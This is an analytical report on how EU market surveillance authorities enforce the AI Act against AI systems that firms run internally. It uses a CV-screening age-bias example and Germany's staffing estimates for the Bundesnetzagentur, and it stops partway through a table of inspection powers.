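# Can product-safety market surveillance authorities oversee AI software used inside firms?

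## How product-safety oversight came to cover AI systems used inside firms

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 and takes effect in stages until 2028. It bans a short list of practices and sets requirements for high-risk AI systems, such as software that sorts job applications or scores loan applicants. National market surveillance authorities do most of the enforcement. They check whether toys, chargers and machines on sale are safe, and can order fixes, withdrawals or fines.

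Market surveillance authorities came to oversee AI systems used inside firms because the EU modelled the AI Act on its product safety law. That model suits some AI quite well, such as the software in a medical device. It less obviously suits a system that a firm runs on its own computers, for its own decisions, and does not sell.

### How EU product law works

EU product law divides the work of checking products between the manufacturer and the state. Before a product goes on sale, the manufacturer carries out a conformity assessment, in which it checks the product against the legal requirements, often using technical standards, keeps the documentation and puts the CE mark on the product. For some riskier products, the manufacturer must bring in a notified body, an organisation officially approved to carry out such assessments for others.

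The state mostly checks products after they reach the market, when market surveillance authorities select some, test them and act against those that fail. The authorities' general powers come from Regulation (EU) 2019/1020, the Market Surveillance Regulation, which has applied since July 2021. *Market surveillance and control of AI systems in the Union market* (Drechsler and Vogiatzoglou, 2025) traces this kind of surveillance to the EU's internal market. Its purpose there is to give the public confidence in goods that cross borders freely and to stop careless firms from undercutting careful ones.

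Before the AI Act, EU countries did not typically use market surveillance authorities to police AI. The European Commission, the EU's executive body, signalled in a 2020 White Paper that it preferred the product-safety model. In the accompanying consultation, 62% of respondents supported combining checks before sale with surveillance afterwards. The Commission's 2021 proposal took this approach, and the final Act kept the core of it.

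Unlike older product laws, the Act also protects fundamental rights, such as the right not to suffer discrimination. Lewis, Lasek-Markey and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping the Regulatory Learning Space for the EU AI Act*, regard this extension of a health and safety scheme as a major source of uncertainty about enforcement. They list as an open question what part the market surveillance authorities will play in deciding whether a system has breached someone's rights.

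Opinion on using market surveillance authorities was divided from the start. Using existing authorities saves the cost of building new ones, and they already have legal powers and procedures. But the legal scholar Lilian Edwards worried that authorities with a product-safety outlook might oversimplify how AI systems work. Drechsler and Vogiatzoglou, who cite her concern, conclude that only time and the first enforcement actions will settle whether market surveillance is the right tool.

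### How the Act reaches inside the firm

Ordinary product law applies when one party supplies a product to another. The AI Act also covers AI systems that a firm puts into use itself. The European Commission's *Article 3* defines a provider as whoever develops an AI system, or has one developed, and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name. "Putting into service" means either supplying a system directly to a deployer for first use or starting to use one's own. A deployer is a firm or public body that uses an AI system under its own authority, except for private, non-professional use.

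So a retailer whose data team writes a program to rank job applicants is both the provider and the deployer of that program, even if it never sells or offers the program to anyone else.

A second step was necessary because lawmakers wrote the Market Surveillance Regulation for "economic operators" who deal in "products", and a firm that only uses software would not normally see itself as an operator or as dealing in products. The first paragraph of the European Commission's *Article 74*, in the consolidated text of 27 July 2026, broadens both terms. Authorities must read "economic operator" in the older regulation as covering every operator under the AI Act, including deployers, and "product" as covering every AI system within the Act's scope.

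Drechsler and Vogiatzoglou think the second rule is meant to end any argument about whether software is a product. They read the first rule as extending the duties that economic operators already had. These are to keep the conformity documents available in a language the authority understands, to tell the authority when a risk becomes apparent, and to cooperate in reducing that risk. I am less sure than their summary suggests that all of these duties make sense for a deployer, since a firm that bought its software may hold few of the documents. The Act's special right for authorities to access documentation and training data applies to providers.

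### Which systems count as high-risk

Most of the Act's requirements apply only to high-risk systems, and a system can enter that category by two routes.

One route to high-risk status runs through Annex I, a list of existing EU product laws. Under the European Commission's *Article 6*, an AI system is high-risk if it is a product covered by one of these laws, or a safety component of one, and the law requires a third-party conformity assessment. Software that guides a surgical robot is the typical case. Here the AI is part of a physical product that somebody already inspects.

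The other route is Annex III, which lists eight sensitive areas of use, including employment, education, and access to essential services such as credit. It covers software based on its purpose, often with no physical product involved. There is usually no outside check before use, because providers certify their own compliance except for biometric identification, as Lewis and colleagues explain. For most Annex III systems, then, the market surveillance authority may be the first outsider to examine the system, if it does so at all.

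A provider can also claim an exemption from Annex III if its system poses no significant risk, for example because it performs only a narrow procedural task or does preparatory work for a human assessment. The provider must document its reasoning and register the system. Systems that profile people, meaning that they automatically evaluate personal characteristics, do not qualify.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved factory machinery from the Annex I products that the Act covers directly to a part of the annex where only a few of the Act's provisions apply. The Commission must now write equivalent AI requirements into the machinery rules, to apply by 2 August 2028. Machinery is probably the workplace AI most like a traditional product, so a larger share of what remains under the Act's own requirements is software.

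### An example: the CV-screening system

Suppose an employer that receives 2,000 job applications a year buys software from a vendor to read CVs, score each applicant and list the best first. The employer then adjusts the software to favour applicants who resemble its past hires, most of whom were under 40 when they joined. Nobody enters applicants' ages, but graduation year and career length are good indicators of age, and the software begins to mark down applicants over 50.

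The European Commission's *Employment* examples classify a tool that filters and ranks candidates from their CVs as high-risk, even where recruiters can overrule it, because its scores are a main input to the decision. Software that only arranges CVs in a searchable database or schedules interviews can use the exemption from the high-risk category. McCann FitzGerald's *Employment Spotlight* likewise concludes from the Commission's draft guidelines that adding a human reviewer does not by itself take a hiring tool out of that category.

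The vendor is the provider and assesses its own product, while the employer is the deployer. If the employer had written the software itself, it would hold both roles and no other company would be involved.

### Who supervises what

Each EU country must designate at least one market surveillance authority for the Act and give it adequate staff and money. Articles 74 and 75 divide oversight between that authority and others as follows.

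| AI system | Supervisor |
|---|---|
| Most Annex III systems, such as those for hiring or education | The general market surveillance authority that the country designates |
| AI in a product under Annex I, Section A, such as a medical device | The authority that already checks that product |
| AI that a bank or insurer uses in direct connection with its financial services, such as credit scoring | The national financial supervisor |
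| AI for policing, border control, courts and elections, including biometric systems for such purposes | The data protection authority, or another body under the same conditions |
| AI that EU institutions use | The European Data Protection Supervisor |
| AI built on a general-purpose model from the same company or group, and AI within a very large online platform or search engine | The Commission's AI Office, with exceptions |

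Countries may choose authorities other than those the table lists for Annex I products and financial services if they make sure the authorities coordinate. Drechsler and Vogiatzoglou say the intention was to use existing expertise and avoid two bodies doing the same work, but they expect the result to be quite a puzzle.

Under the relevant article of the Act, the financial supervisor is responsible for an AI system only where the system has a direct connection with financial services. Drechsler and Vogiatzoglou give building maintenance as a task that would fall outside this rule. One of the Act's recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before the articles, is broader and seems to give the supervisor any AI system that a regulated institution provides or uses. A bank's CV-screening tool is a borderline case. On the narrow reading, the general authority oversees that tool and the financial supervisor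 oversees the bank's credit-scoring tool, although the same department may run both.

The AI Office is the part of the European Commission that oversees general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. Under the Commission's *Article 75*, it has exclusive responsibility for an AI system when the same provider, or companies in the same group, developed both the system and the general-purpose model it is built on. This responsibility covers a deployer only if the deployer is also the provider or belongs to the provider's group.

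If the vendor in the example built its CV screener on its own general-purpose model, the AI Office supervises the vendor and the national authority supervises the employer. A national inspector who found the pattern against older applicants, and suspected that the vendor's design partly caused it, would have to send a reasoned request to the AI Office, which has up to four months to say whether it will act. If the vendor rented the model from an unrelated company, the national authority supervises both vendor and employer. If that authority cannot get the information it needs about the model, the AI Office must supply what it considers relevant within 30 days.

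This division is defensible because a handful of companies make the large models, and 27 countries would otherwise each have to investigate them. But no authority can see the whole chain from model to rejected applicant without asking another for information.

### What applies now and what comes later

The dates changed in July 2026, when the Digital Omnibus postponed the main high-risk rules. The amended schedule, in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application*, has these steps that matter for systems inside firms:

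- 2 February 2025: the definitions and the first bans took effect.
- 2 August 2025: the rules on designating authorities and on penalties took effect, along with those for general-purpose models.
- 2 August 2026: most of the remaining provisions took effect, including Article 74.
- 2 December 2027: the classification rules, the technical requirements and the duties of providers and deployers take effect for Annex III systems.
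- 2 August 2028: the same takes effect for Annex I systems.

According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, enforcement since August 2026 has covered the bans, transparency rules, AI literacy and general-purpose models. One of the bans concerns emotion recognition in the workplace, so an authority could already investigate an employer whose software infers staff members' moods from their faces. It could not yet hold the CV-screening vendor to the high-risk requirements.

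The lawmakers said the delay was mainly because the technical standards were late and countries were late in setting up their authorities. As a result, as of December 2026, there is no record of authorities enforcing the high-risk requirements. Any judgement about how well they will do so has to rest on their preparations and on comparable regimes, such as ordinary product checks, data protection and bank supervision.

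The delay also widens the gap in coverage of older systems. The high-risk rules do not apply to a system that was already on the market or in service before the relevant date, unless its design changes significantly afterwards. The Omnibus recitals explain that this depends on the date of the first unit. If the vendor sold its first copy of the CV screener in 2026, a copy sold to another employer in 2029 would also be exempt, provided the design had not changed significantly. The high-risk rules would cover the screener only if the vendor launched it on or after 2 December 2027 or significantly redesigned it after that date. The bans apply regardless. It is hard to estimate how much of the software now in use will stay outside the high-risk rules for this reason, though software vendors tend to redesign their products more often than appliance makers do.

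### How such a system differs from goods

An authority with doubts about a phone charger can buy one, and the Market Surveillance Regulation lets inspectors buy samples under a cover identity and take them apart. They can't buy the employer's CV screener in the same way. An inspector might manage to get the vendor's standard version, but that is not the version that scored the applicants, and if the employer had written the software itself, there would be no copy outside the firm. Article 74 of the AI Act allows authorities to carry out sampling and unannounced inspections remotely, but Drechsler and Vogiatzoglou found no explanation in the Act of what that means in practice.

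An inspector would also learn less from the standard version than from a sample charger, because installations of the same CV screener can behave differently, whereas chargers from one production line behave in nearly the same way. The vendor could test its system on a balanced set of CVs and truthfully report no age effect, since the effect in the example comes from the employer's settings and hiring history. The Omnibus notes in its recitals that harmful bias can result from what deployers do. It now lets deployers process sensitive personal data, under strict conditions, to detect and correct such bias, but does not oblige them to look for it.

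The system also changes after delivery. The vendor sends updates, the employer changes a setting before a recruitment drive, and last year's hires become the pattern for this year's screening. The Act treats a change as a "substantial modification" if the provider's original conformity assessment did not foresee it and it affects compliance, or if it alters the system's intended purpose. A change of settings that the vendor planned for does not count, whatever its effect on older applicants. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, argue that the Act tacitly assumes a system has clear limits when it goes into use and a fairly stable risk afterwards. They think this assumption might be workable for many conventional systems and fails mainly for AI agents, which act over long periods with little supervision. A CV screener is conventional by that standard, but an inspection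 in March may still reveal little about how it works in October.

The harm is also harder to see than that of a faulty charger, which leaves its user with a burnt product. The European Commission acknowledges on its *AI Act* page that it can be difficult to assess whether an AI system has unfairly disadvantaged someone in a hiring decision. In an invented but plausible example, 400 of 2,000 applicants are over 50, and the employer invites 200 people, one in ten, to interview. If applicants in both age groups were equally suitable, a system that ignored age would invite about 40 of the over-50s, while the adjusted system invites 20.

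That leaves 380 older applicants with a rejection. A fair system would have rejected about 360 of them, and none of the 380 can tell whether they are among the 20 it would have invited. The gap is clear across the full year, because chance alone would produce a shortfall that large far less than once in a thousand years of recruiting. It is very hard to detect in a sample of 100 files. Such a sample would contain about 20 older applicants, and the inspector would expect to see one invitation among them instead of two. A fair system would also produce one invitation or none in about four out of ten such samples.

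So the evidence exists only in the complete set of outcomes, sorted by age, which the employer holds. Even with those outcomes, the inspector would still have to check for other causes of a gap in invitations. Older applicants might, for instance, have applied more often for the jobs with the most competition.

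## The national authorities, their staff and their technical skills

An inspector would need some training in statistics, and probably several weeks, to analyse the outcomes in the CV-screening example. Each EU country decides which authority does this work and how many staff it has. By December 2026 many countries had chosen an authority, at least on paper. Much less is public about staffing, and Germany's figures are the most useful because they divide the work by task.

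### Which countries have named an authority

EU countries had to name their market surveillance authorities by 2 August 2025, and most were late. One week before the deadline, Pinto (2025), in *Who Oversees AI in the EU?*, found that 21 of the 27 had not yet submitted an implementing law and that 13 had not announced which authorities they would choose.

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that follows the Act's implementation, did a similar count on 17 June 2026. Nine countries had designated both a market surveillance authority and a notifying authority, the body that approves and monitors notified bodies. Another 12 had taken partial steps, usually a bill or an announcement. Austria, Belgium, Bulgaria, Croatia, Estonia and Greece had designated neither.

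Germany has since joined the first group. Its implementing law took effect on 29 July 2026 and made the Bundesnetzagentur (Federal Network Agency) the main market surveillance authority for AI, the national contact point and the office for complaints (Bundesnetzagentur, 2026). If nothing else had changed, the count would now be 10, 11 and 6. It is probably somewhat better, since the lower house of the Polish parliament passed Poland's bill in June.

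A later survey looks more encouraging. *Who Will Enforce the EU AI Act?* (Cabas Arráiz, 2026) covers the 27 EU countries plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway as of September, and lists only Bulgaria and Iceland as pending or undefined. But it seems to include bodies that governments only planned to appoint. For instance, it lists an authority for both Austria and Belgium, although neither country had formally appointed one as of June.

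The delay already matters, because a country that has not made a designation has no national authority to enforce the Act's bans. If an employer there used banned emotion-recognition software, its employees would have to rely on other laws, such as data protection law. The European Commission can start infringement proceedings against a country that misses the deadline, according to its *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act*.

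### One authority or many

Cyprus has the simplest arrangement. Its Commissioner of Communications is the market surveillance authority, the notifying authority and the contact point. Lithuania's arrangement is nearly as simple. Its communications regulator is in charge of market surveillance, and a separate agency is the notifying authority.

Ireland instead gave the role to 15 existing bodies, with a minister as the contact point until a new National AI Office takes over. Finland also uses existing authorities, including those for energy, medicines, and transport and communications. A Dutch draft law of April 2026 names ten sectoral authorities. The data protection authority and the inspectorate for digital infrastructure would coordinate them.

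Cyprus, Lithuania, Slovenia, Finland and Germany have made their communications regulators the main authority or the contact point, and in June the Czech Republic, Portugal, Romania and Sweden were planning to do the same. These regulators employ engineers and are used to dealing with large companies, but they have had less reason to learn how employers choose staff or when a neutral-looking criterion amounts to age discrimination.

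Cabas Arráiz found 41 market surveillance authorities in 30 countries, but *There are around 2,000 AI market surveillance authorities in the EU*, an article by the law firm CMS, counts about 2,000 in the EU alone. The CMS figure covers every authority responsible for any kind of regulated product, including Greece's recycling agency and a regional inspectorate in Madeira. Most of these will never deal with software that a firm uses internally, so the smaller number is more informative for hiring or credit systems.

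Labels such as "centralised" are not very reliable either. Cabas Arráiz classes 67% of the countries as spread-out and 27% as centralised, and puts Germany and the Netherlands in the centralised group. Yet Fetic (2026) expects a three-digit number of German authorities to have AI duties, in *Stellungnahme zum Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Durchführung der Verordnung über künstliche Intelligenz*, a statement to the German parliament for the non-profit appliedAI Institute. The label depends on whether one looks at the leading authority or at every authority with powers.

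In Germany, the authority that supervises a CV screener depends on who uses it. The Bundesnetzagentur supervises CV screeners used by private employers. If a ministry of one of the 16 federal states uses the same product, an authority chosen by that state supervises it. BaFin, the federal financial supervisor, supervises banks' credit-scoring systems.

The argument for spreading the work is that each authority knows its sector and firms keep their existing contact. But coordinating the authorities takes staff time. In its implementing bill, the German government estimated that the states alone would spend about 5.26 million minutes a year cooperating with other authorities. That is about 55 full-time posts at 1,600 hours each, roughly three times as many as the Bundesnetzagentur would get for its own market surveillance.

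### Germany's estimate of the work

The Bundesregierung, Germany's federal government, sent its bill, the *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Durchführung der Verordnung (EU) 2024/1689* (2026), to parliament in March 2026. It estimated that the Bundesnetzagentur needed 33.2 specialist posts, plus 9.8 support posts for work such as personnel management, IT and procurement. It also estimated how many minutes a year each task would take. The Bundesnetzagentur's share, in hours and full-time posts, is as follows.

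| Task at the Bundesnetzagentur | Hours a year | Full-time posts |
|---|---|---|
| Market surveillance | 28,480 | 17.8 |
| Handling complaints | 9,216 | 5.8 |
| Tests of high-risk systems in real conditions | 9,200 | 5.8 |
| Competence centre for other authorities | 6,400 | 4.0 |
| Regulatory sandbox | 5,328 | 3.3 |
| Other support for innovation | 3,072 | 1.9 |
| Contact point | 2,800 | 1.8 |
| Fines | 2,656 | 1.7 |
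| Approval of notified bodies | 1,600 | 1.0 |
| Total (posts rounded) | 68,752 | 43.0 |

The rows add up to all 43 posts, so the 17.8 posts for market surveillance seem to include some support staff. If support staff make up the same share of each task's posts, which is a guess, about 13.7 of the 17.8 are specialists.

These people are responsible for AI in hiring, the management of workers, education, critical infrastructure and radio equipment, as well as for the transparency rules and the bans. The same row appears to cover an independent chamber within the agency that oversees AI for policing, border control and the courts.

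The agency also has 11 posts for real-world tests, other help for innovators and the sandbox, a scheme in which firms develop and test AI systems under an authority's guidance. Some of this work has a deadline, because a firm's application to test a high-risk system in real conditions counts as approved if the authority does not answer within 30 days. Inspections on the agency's own initiative have no such deadline, so managers will probably postpone them first if the agency is short of staff.

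Other German authorities get more time for market surveillance than the Bundesnetzagentur does. BaFin estimates 1,879,980 minutes a year, or 19.6 posts, for overseeing the AI systems of banks, insurers and other financial firms. That is slightly more than the Bundesnetzagentur would have for hiring, education, infrastructure and all its other areas together.

The federal states have by far the largest share, with about 16.5 million minutes, or 172 posts. The government extrapolated this figure from a survey of states that carry out 76.5% of all state market surveillance. Most of that time is for products under Annex I, since the states' existing product authorities would now have to check the AI in the devices they already inspect. About four-fifths of Germany's planned time for AI market surveillance therefore goes to people who inspect physical goods, while private employers' hiring software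 falls to the 17.8 posts at the Bundesnetzagentur. The states may need less time than estimated, because the Digital Omnibus has since removed factory machinery from the products that the Act covers directly.

The government acknowledges that all these figures are uncertain. Several agencies found the effort hard to estimate because nothing comparable existed before. The government expects to adjust capacity after an evaluation, which is due around mid-2029, three years after the law took effect. By then the high-risk rules for Annex III systems will have applied for about a year and a half. Fetic wanted a first review of the agency's advisory work after 12 months.

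### How many investigations the hours would buy

The government did not estimate how long a single investigation takes. It said cases vary so much that a typical figure would be falsely precise. Converting hours into a number of investigations therefore requires an assumption about the length of each one.

If each investigation takes 200 hours, an eighth of one person's working year, 28,480 hours are enough for about 142 investigations a year. If each takes 500 hours, nearly a third of a working year, they are enough for about 57. A simple case with a cooperative firm might fit into 200 hours, but a contested one that needs an analysis of several years' data, an outside expert and a legal hearing could easily take more than 500.

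Both results are probably too high because they assume that support staff investigate, that nobody spends time on training or on guidance for firms, and that every investigation concerns a firm's software rather than another product, such as a connected toy with a radio chip. Without the support staff, the results drop to about 110 and 44.

There is no official count yet of the high-risk systems in use in Germany to compare with these numbers. The agency could examine every high-risk system in its areas once in five years only if there were at most about 710 of them at 200 hours each, or 285 at 500 hours. The KI Bundesverband, the German AI industry association, alone represents more than 650 companies and experts, and most employers who buy hiring software are not members.

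Speaking for that association, Kilian (2026) questioned in *Stellungnahme zum Gesetzesentwurf der Bundesregierung zur Durchführung der Verordnung über Künstliche Intelligenz* whether 43 posts were adequate. He recommended calculating staffing needs from the estimated number of high-risk systems and a realistic time for each case. He cited surveys suggesting that 20% to 40% of the AI systems in companies could be high-risk. That range may be too high, since two of the surveys date from 2022 and 2023, before lawmakers had finished the Act. Still, even a few per cent would be far more than a team of this size could check in a five-year cycle.

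This complaint comes from the industry that the agency will supervise. Companies want quick answers and approvals, and a short-staffed agency delays them. They want more staff for advice and sandboxes but not necessarily more inspectors, although Kilian's argument about high-risk systems also applies to inspectors.

The low number matters less if the agency investigates vendors rather than employers. Suppose 50 vendors supplied CV screeners to 10,000 German employers. Investigating all the vendors at 500 hours each would take 25,000 hours, which is less than one year's budget. Investigating all the employers at 200 hours each would take 70 years. A small team could therefore check the vendors of a widely used product quite thoroughly, but it could visit only a tiny fraction of the employers, and in the CV-screening example the fault lies in the employer's settings.

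### What the budget has granted

The estimate of 43 posts described a need and did not create any posts. The need grew slightly during the parliamentary process, after amendments gave the agency more coordination work and a register of high-risk AI in critical infrastructure. In their June report for the parliament's budget committee, *Bericht des Haushaltsausschusses*, Schäfer, Hoppermann and colleagues (2026) put it at 45 posts, of which 35.2 were specialist and 9.8 support. They also added €4 million in one-off costs from 2027 to 2030, which took the total to €7 million.

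According to the same committee report, the ministries concerned should find the money and posts in their own budgets, with details to follow in each year's budget negotiations. The law gave the agency its duties in July 2026 without settling its staffing.

Moraht (2026) reported in August, in *Aufsicht ohne Aufseher* for the news service Tagesspiegel Background, that the government planned no further posts for the agency's work on services and platforms, despite its growing list of digital laws. That list includes the AI Act and the EU's rules for online platforms and for access to data. Moraht described the gap between the calculated need and the planned posts as huge.

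The draft federal budget for 2027 would also cut posts across the federal administration by 2%, according to *Haushalt 2027* (2026), a notice from the Bundestag, the German parliament. In November the budget committee approved €1.52 billion for the digital ministry, about €72 million more than the government had proposed, according to a later Bundestag notice. The ministry is supposed to fund the Bundesnetzagentur's AI work, so more money may be available for it. But the €1.52 billion is for the whole ministry, and the figure does not show whether the agency got any inspectors.

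Money for equipment seems easier to find than money for people. The original bill provided €6.3 million a year in running costs for IT, the sandbox and a link to the EU database, compared with €3.7 million in direct salary costs for the specialist posts. However, the agency can move people over from other tasks, and it already runs an advice service on the AI Act. If it had half the planned time for market surveillance, the estimate would fall to about 71 investigations a year at 200 hours each, or 28 at 500 hours each.

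### Staff in other countries

Spain set up a dedicated agency for AI supervision, AESIA, in 2023. According to Kilian, it had around 55 staff in March 2026. He noted that its remit is somewhat narrower than the Bundesnetzagentur's and that Spain's AI industry is much smaller than Germany's. According to CMS, AESIA would supervise most of the bans, the transparency rules and the first five areas of Annex III, which include hiring and credit, under the Spanish draft law.

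Spain has a little over half of Germany's population, so AESIA has about twice as many staff per inhabitant as the Bundesnetzagentur would have with all its planned posts filled. This comparison is rough because AESIA's figure counts people, while Germany's counts posts that may stay empty, and BaFin and the German states have separate teams. At EU level, the AI Office's evaluation unit has 36 staff, Stan (2026) reported in July in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*.

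Comparable staffing figures are hard to find for Ireland, the Netherlands, Italy, Poland and France. In decentralised systems, this is partly because it is unclear who counts as AI staff. If an Irish body adds AI to its existing work, outsiders can't tell from its total headcount how many inspectors will handle AI cases. Poland's bill creates a new commission, whose staff would be easier to count. Italy has given the main role to its cybersecurity agency, which has many other duties.

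Article 70(6) of the Act required each country to report to the Commission by 2 August 2025, and every two years afterwards, on the money and staff of its authorities and whether they are adequate. The Commission passes these reports to the AI Board, made up of the countries' representatives, which discusses them and may make recommendations. The article does not require anyone to publish them. The next reports are due in August 2027, four months before the high-risk rules for Annex III systems begin, which leaves little time to hire and train staff.

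### The skills the Act requires

Article 70(3) of the Act requires authorities to have enough staff "permanently available" with an in-depth understanding of a list of subjects, and countries must review their needs every year. Under the German bill, several bodies would share the expertise on that list, roughly as follows.

| Expertise that the Act requires | Where Germany would mainly find it |
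|---|---|
| AI technologies, data and computing | The Bundesnetzagentur and its competence centre, with outside experts |
| Protection of personal data | The federal data protection commissioner, with 4.6 extra posts |
| Cybersecurity | The Federal Office for Information Security, with 13 extra posts |
| Fundamental rights | The data protection commissioner and the Federal Anti-Discrimination Agency, with 2.5 posts for cooperation |
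| Health and safety risks | The authorities that already check products |
| Standards and legal requirements | The product authorities and the Bundesnetzagentur |

The first row is the weakest. The government concedes in the bill that its staff often have broad knowledge but lack specialisation in particular fields of AI. It says the competence centre must bring in outside experts because the Act's general requirements for AI are impossible to follow without them. It expects to need fewer of them in the medium term as staff learn.

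That frank admission fits badly with the words "permanently available". An expert on a short contract can explain a neural network to an inspector, but someone on the permanent staff has to notice that an explanation is necessary. The Act is less clear about whether each authority must hold all the required skills or whether a country's authorities can hold them jointly. Germany has in effect chosen the joint reading.

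The state of Hesse raised a similar concern about a draft of the law. The *Stellungnahme zum Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Durchführung der Verordnung (EU) 2024/1689* from the Hessisches Ministerium für Digitalisierung und Innovation warned that the authorities for medical devices and other products would have to protect fundamental rights, which is outside their usual field. Hesse wanted a binding right to help from the competence centre. It also thought the agency's success and acceptance would depend on whether it built up enough staff and skills.

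Fetic made the same point about people who check AI for policing, migration and the courts. They need to understand effects on rights and how public bodies work, as well as product safety, and she asked for job profiles that required this. The authorities that protect fundamental rights could supply some of this knowledge. All 27 countries have named theirs, and CMS counted 208 in total. These authorities can demand documents that the Act requires firms to keep, but this power does not make them market surveillance authorities.

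CMS also doubts the authorities' technical skills. The Act lets them demand the source code of a high-risk system as a last resort, but the firm's article suggests that most would find the code too long, too changeable and too difficult to interpret. CMS has some reason to argue this, because its clients would have to hand over the code. The point is still plausible, particularly for the smaller product authorities on its list.

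Some cases need less AI expertise than this discussion implies. In the CV-screening example, an inspector who has the full outcomes can find the gap between older and younger applicants with a simple statistical comparison. At that stage, a discrimination lawyer would be more useful than a machine-learning engineer. The engineer is needed next, to work out whether the vendor's design, the employer's settings or the hiring history caused the gap, and therefore which company has to fix it.

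### Pay and hiring

The authorities need the same AI specialists as the companies they supervise. The German government expects a shortage of these specialists and gave this as a reason not to divide the Bundesnetzagentur's role among several authorities, which would have competed for them.

The bill also gives some indication of what the state can pay. The government put the labour cost of an hour's work in the top career track of the federal civil service, which normally requires a master's degree, at €67.60. That comes to about €108,000 a year for a full-time post, and the salary is only part of that. People who can test complex models are in demand, and companies that develop such models can often offer them more.

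The federal states are in a harder position. Only 14% of their planned time for market surveillance is in the top career track, compared with 73% at the Bundesnetzagentur and 99% at BaFin. Their average labour cost per post would be about €75,000. This is probably because much product inspection doesn't need a master's degree. But Hesse expects these same authorities to examine AI systems on their own and decide whether a system is high-risk.

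Kilian sees pay as an argument for a federal authority, which has more freedom than the states to pay specialists and can offer them more interesting work. He also complains that the state media authorities, which supervise AI in journalism and advertising, have built up little visible technical expertise in AI and that their resources vary widely from state to state.

### Whether shared expertise can make small teams enough

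Supporters of small national teams can reply that the 27 EU countries do not each need a full set of AI specialists. A vendor usually sells much the same product across Europe, so one technical investigation could serve every authority. Specialists are scarce, and in a central team they see more cases and learn faster than they would alone in a regional office. The EU and Germany have planned for this sharing.

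At EU level, the Act provides for a scientific panel of up to 60 independent experts, with one to three from each country. As Pinto explains, the panel supports the AI Office on general-purpose models and can also help national authorities that ask. Countries may have to pay for its advice. Under Article 84, the Commission must also designate at least one EU testing support structure for AI, which can carry out tests and give authorities independent technical advice. National authorities can also propose joint investigations with the Commission.

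In Germany, the competence centre at the Bundesnetzagentur has the job of helping all the other authorities with difficult decisions. Under the original bill, it would have helped on request. The June 2026 amendments gave it a more active role, which includes providing training, general information and recommendations on how to check systems. A federal-state committee on AI will work alongside it.

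The centre is small for that job. Its four posts provide 6,400 hours a year. If only 100 authorities had AI duties, the bottom of Fetic's three-digit range, each could count on 64 hours a year, or about eight working days. If both posts added in June went to the centre, each authority's share would rise to 96 hours. That is useful for training and a few hard questions, but a single difficult investigation would use up several authorities' shares.

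The scientific panel has a similar limit. It has sixty experts, about two per country, and they have other work for the AI Office. Hesse welcomed the competence centre in principle but noted that even in the best case the product authorities would have extra work, because they must still check the systems themselves. It doubted whether the centre could supply the right expertise quickly enough.

Shared expertise helps most with recurring questions, such as how to test a common type of hiring model for age bias. Once someone has written a good method, every authority can use it, so a team of 18 could do the work of a larger one. The German government also wants authorities to automate their own work with AI where that is safe and economical. If such tools halved the hours per investigation, the Bundesnetzagentur could complete 284 investigations instead of 142 with the same staff time. Reading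 documents and analysing outcome data seem the easiest parts to speed up, while interviews and legal hearings are likely to take as long as before.

Local work is harder to share. Someone has to write to the employer, get the records, ask why the software's settings changed before a recruitment drive and defend the decision in court. A panel of sixty experts cannot do this for thousands of firms, and the Bundesnetzagentur would run out of staff time long before it reached them all.

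The panel and the competence centre mostly help authorities that already have a case or a question. An authority with no reason to suspect the employer in the example would have nothing to ask them.

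## How an inspection works, for a product and for a system inside a firm

Inspectors who check goods seldom need a tip-off, because they can order a suspiciously cheap charger from a shopping website like any other customer. They cannot find CV-screening software in an employer's personnel department this way, although they formally have more powers there than in a shop.

### How authorities check a phone charger

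*Good Practice for Market Surveillance* (2025) divides a check into four stages: choosing a target, taking samples, assessing compliance, and enforcement. It is the guide of the EU Product Compliance Network, a forum of national authorities and the European Commission, and a working group of the network revised it in August 2025.

Authorities start by surveying the market to choose what to inspect. The network advises them to find out how many chargers are on sale, who makes and imports them, and each firm's market share and sales channels. Results of earlier checks are in ICSMS, a database that the authorities share. Article 11 of the Market Surveillance Regulation (consolidated text on EUR-Lex, the EU's law database, 2024) requires them to consider factors including the likely hazard, the firm's past record, complaints and media reports. In practice, they usually check a model with 50,000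 buyers before one with 500. Where an authority knows little about a product or its seller, the network thinks random selection can help.

The inspector then gets some chargers by buying them under a cover identity, collecting them from a wholesaler or asking customs to hold a shipment.

Next, the inspector works out which firm is responsible, usually the manufacturer or importer, and asks for the declaration of conformity and the technical file, which includes circuit diagrams and the manufacturer's own test reports. A laboratory then repeats the important measurements. It might check whether the insulation between the mains side and the phone side withstands the voltage set in the technical standard. If the charger fails, the inspector estimates how badly it could hurt someone and how likely that is.

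Before issuing an order, the authority must normally give the firm at least 10 working days to respond, and it must state the exact grounds. It can require a warning label, a repair, a recall or the destruction of the stock. The network wants authorities to approach the manufacturer or importer before the shop or at the same time, because those firms can correct the product across Europe. Countries may let authorities charge the firm for testing.

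If the risk is serious and extends beyond one country, the authority alerts the Commission through RAPEX, the EU's rapid alert system. Once one authority decides that a product breaks the rules, authorities elsewhere in the EU presume the same unless their own investigation shows otherwise. Authorities in all 27 countries can therefore take a charger off sale on the basis of a test in one laboratory.

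The German government still describes the work in these terms in the notes to its AI implementing bill, the Bundestag's *Gesetz zur Durchführung der Verordnung über künstliche Intelligenz* (2026). According to the notes, inspectors check products with customs, online with the help of platforms, and through anonymous test purchases online and in shops. None of these methods would reach the employer's version of the CV screener. The powers in the bill go well beyond them.

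### The powers that reach inside a firm

Article 14(4) of the Market Surveillance Regulation lists the minimum powers that every country must give its authorities. Article 74 of the AI Act lets authorities use two of these powers remotely and adds two more. Lawmakers did not change Article 74 when they amended the Act in July 2026, as the list of changes in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows.

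| Power | Legal basis | Use in the CV-screening example |
|---|---|---|
| Demand documents, data and technical information, and copy them | Regulation 2019/1020, Art. 14(4)(a) | The vendor's test reports, the employer's settings and logs |
| Inspect on site without notice | Art. 14(4)(d), also remotely | See the software as it runs, before anyone changes the settings |
| Enter business premises | Art. 14(4)(e) | The personnel department or server room |
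| Open an investigation on the authority's own initiative | Art. 14(4)(f) | Examine the employer without a complaint |
| Obtain samples and reverse-engineer them | Art. 14(4)(j), also remotely | Take a copy of the installed software |
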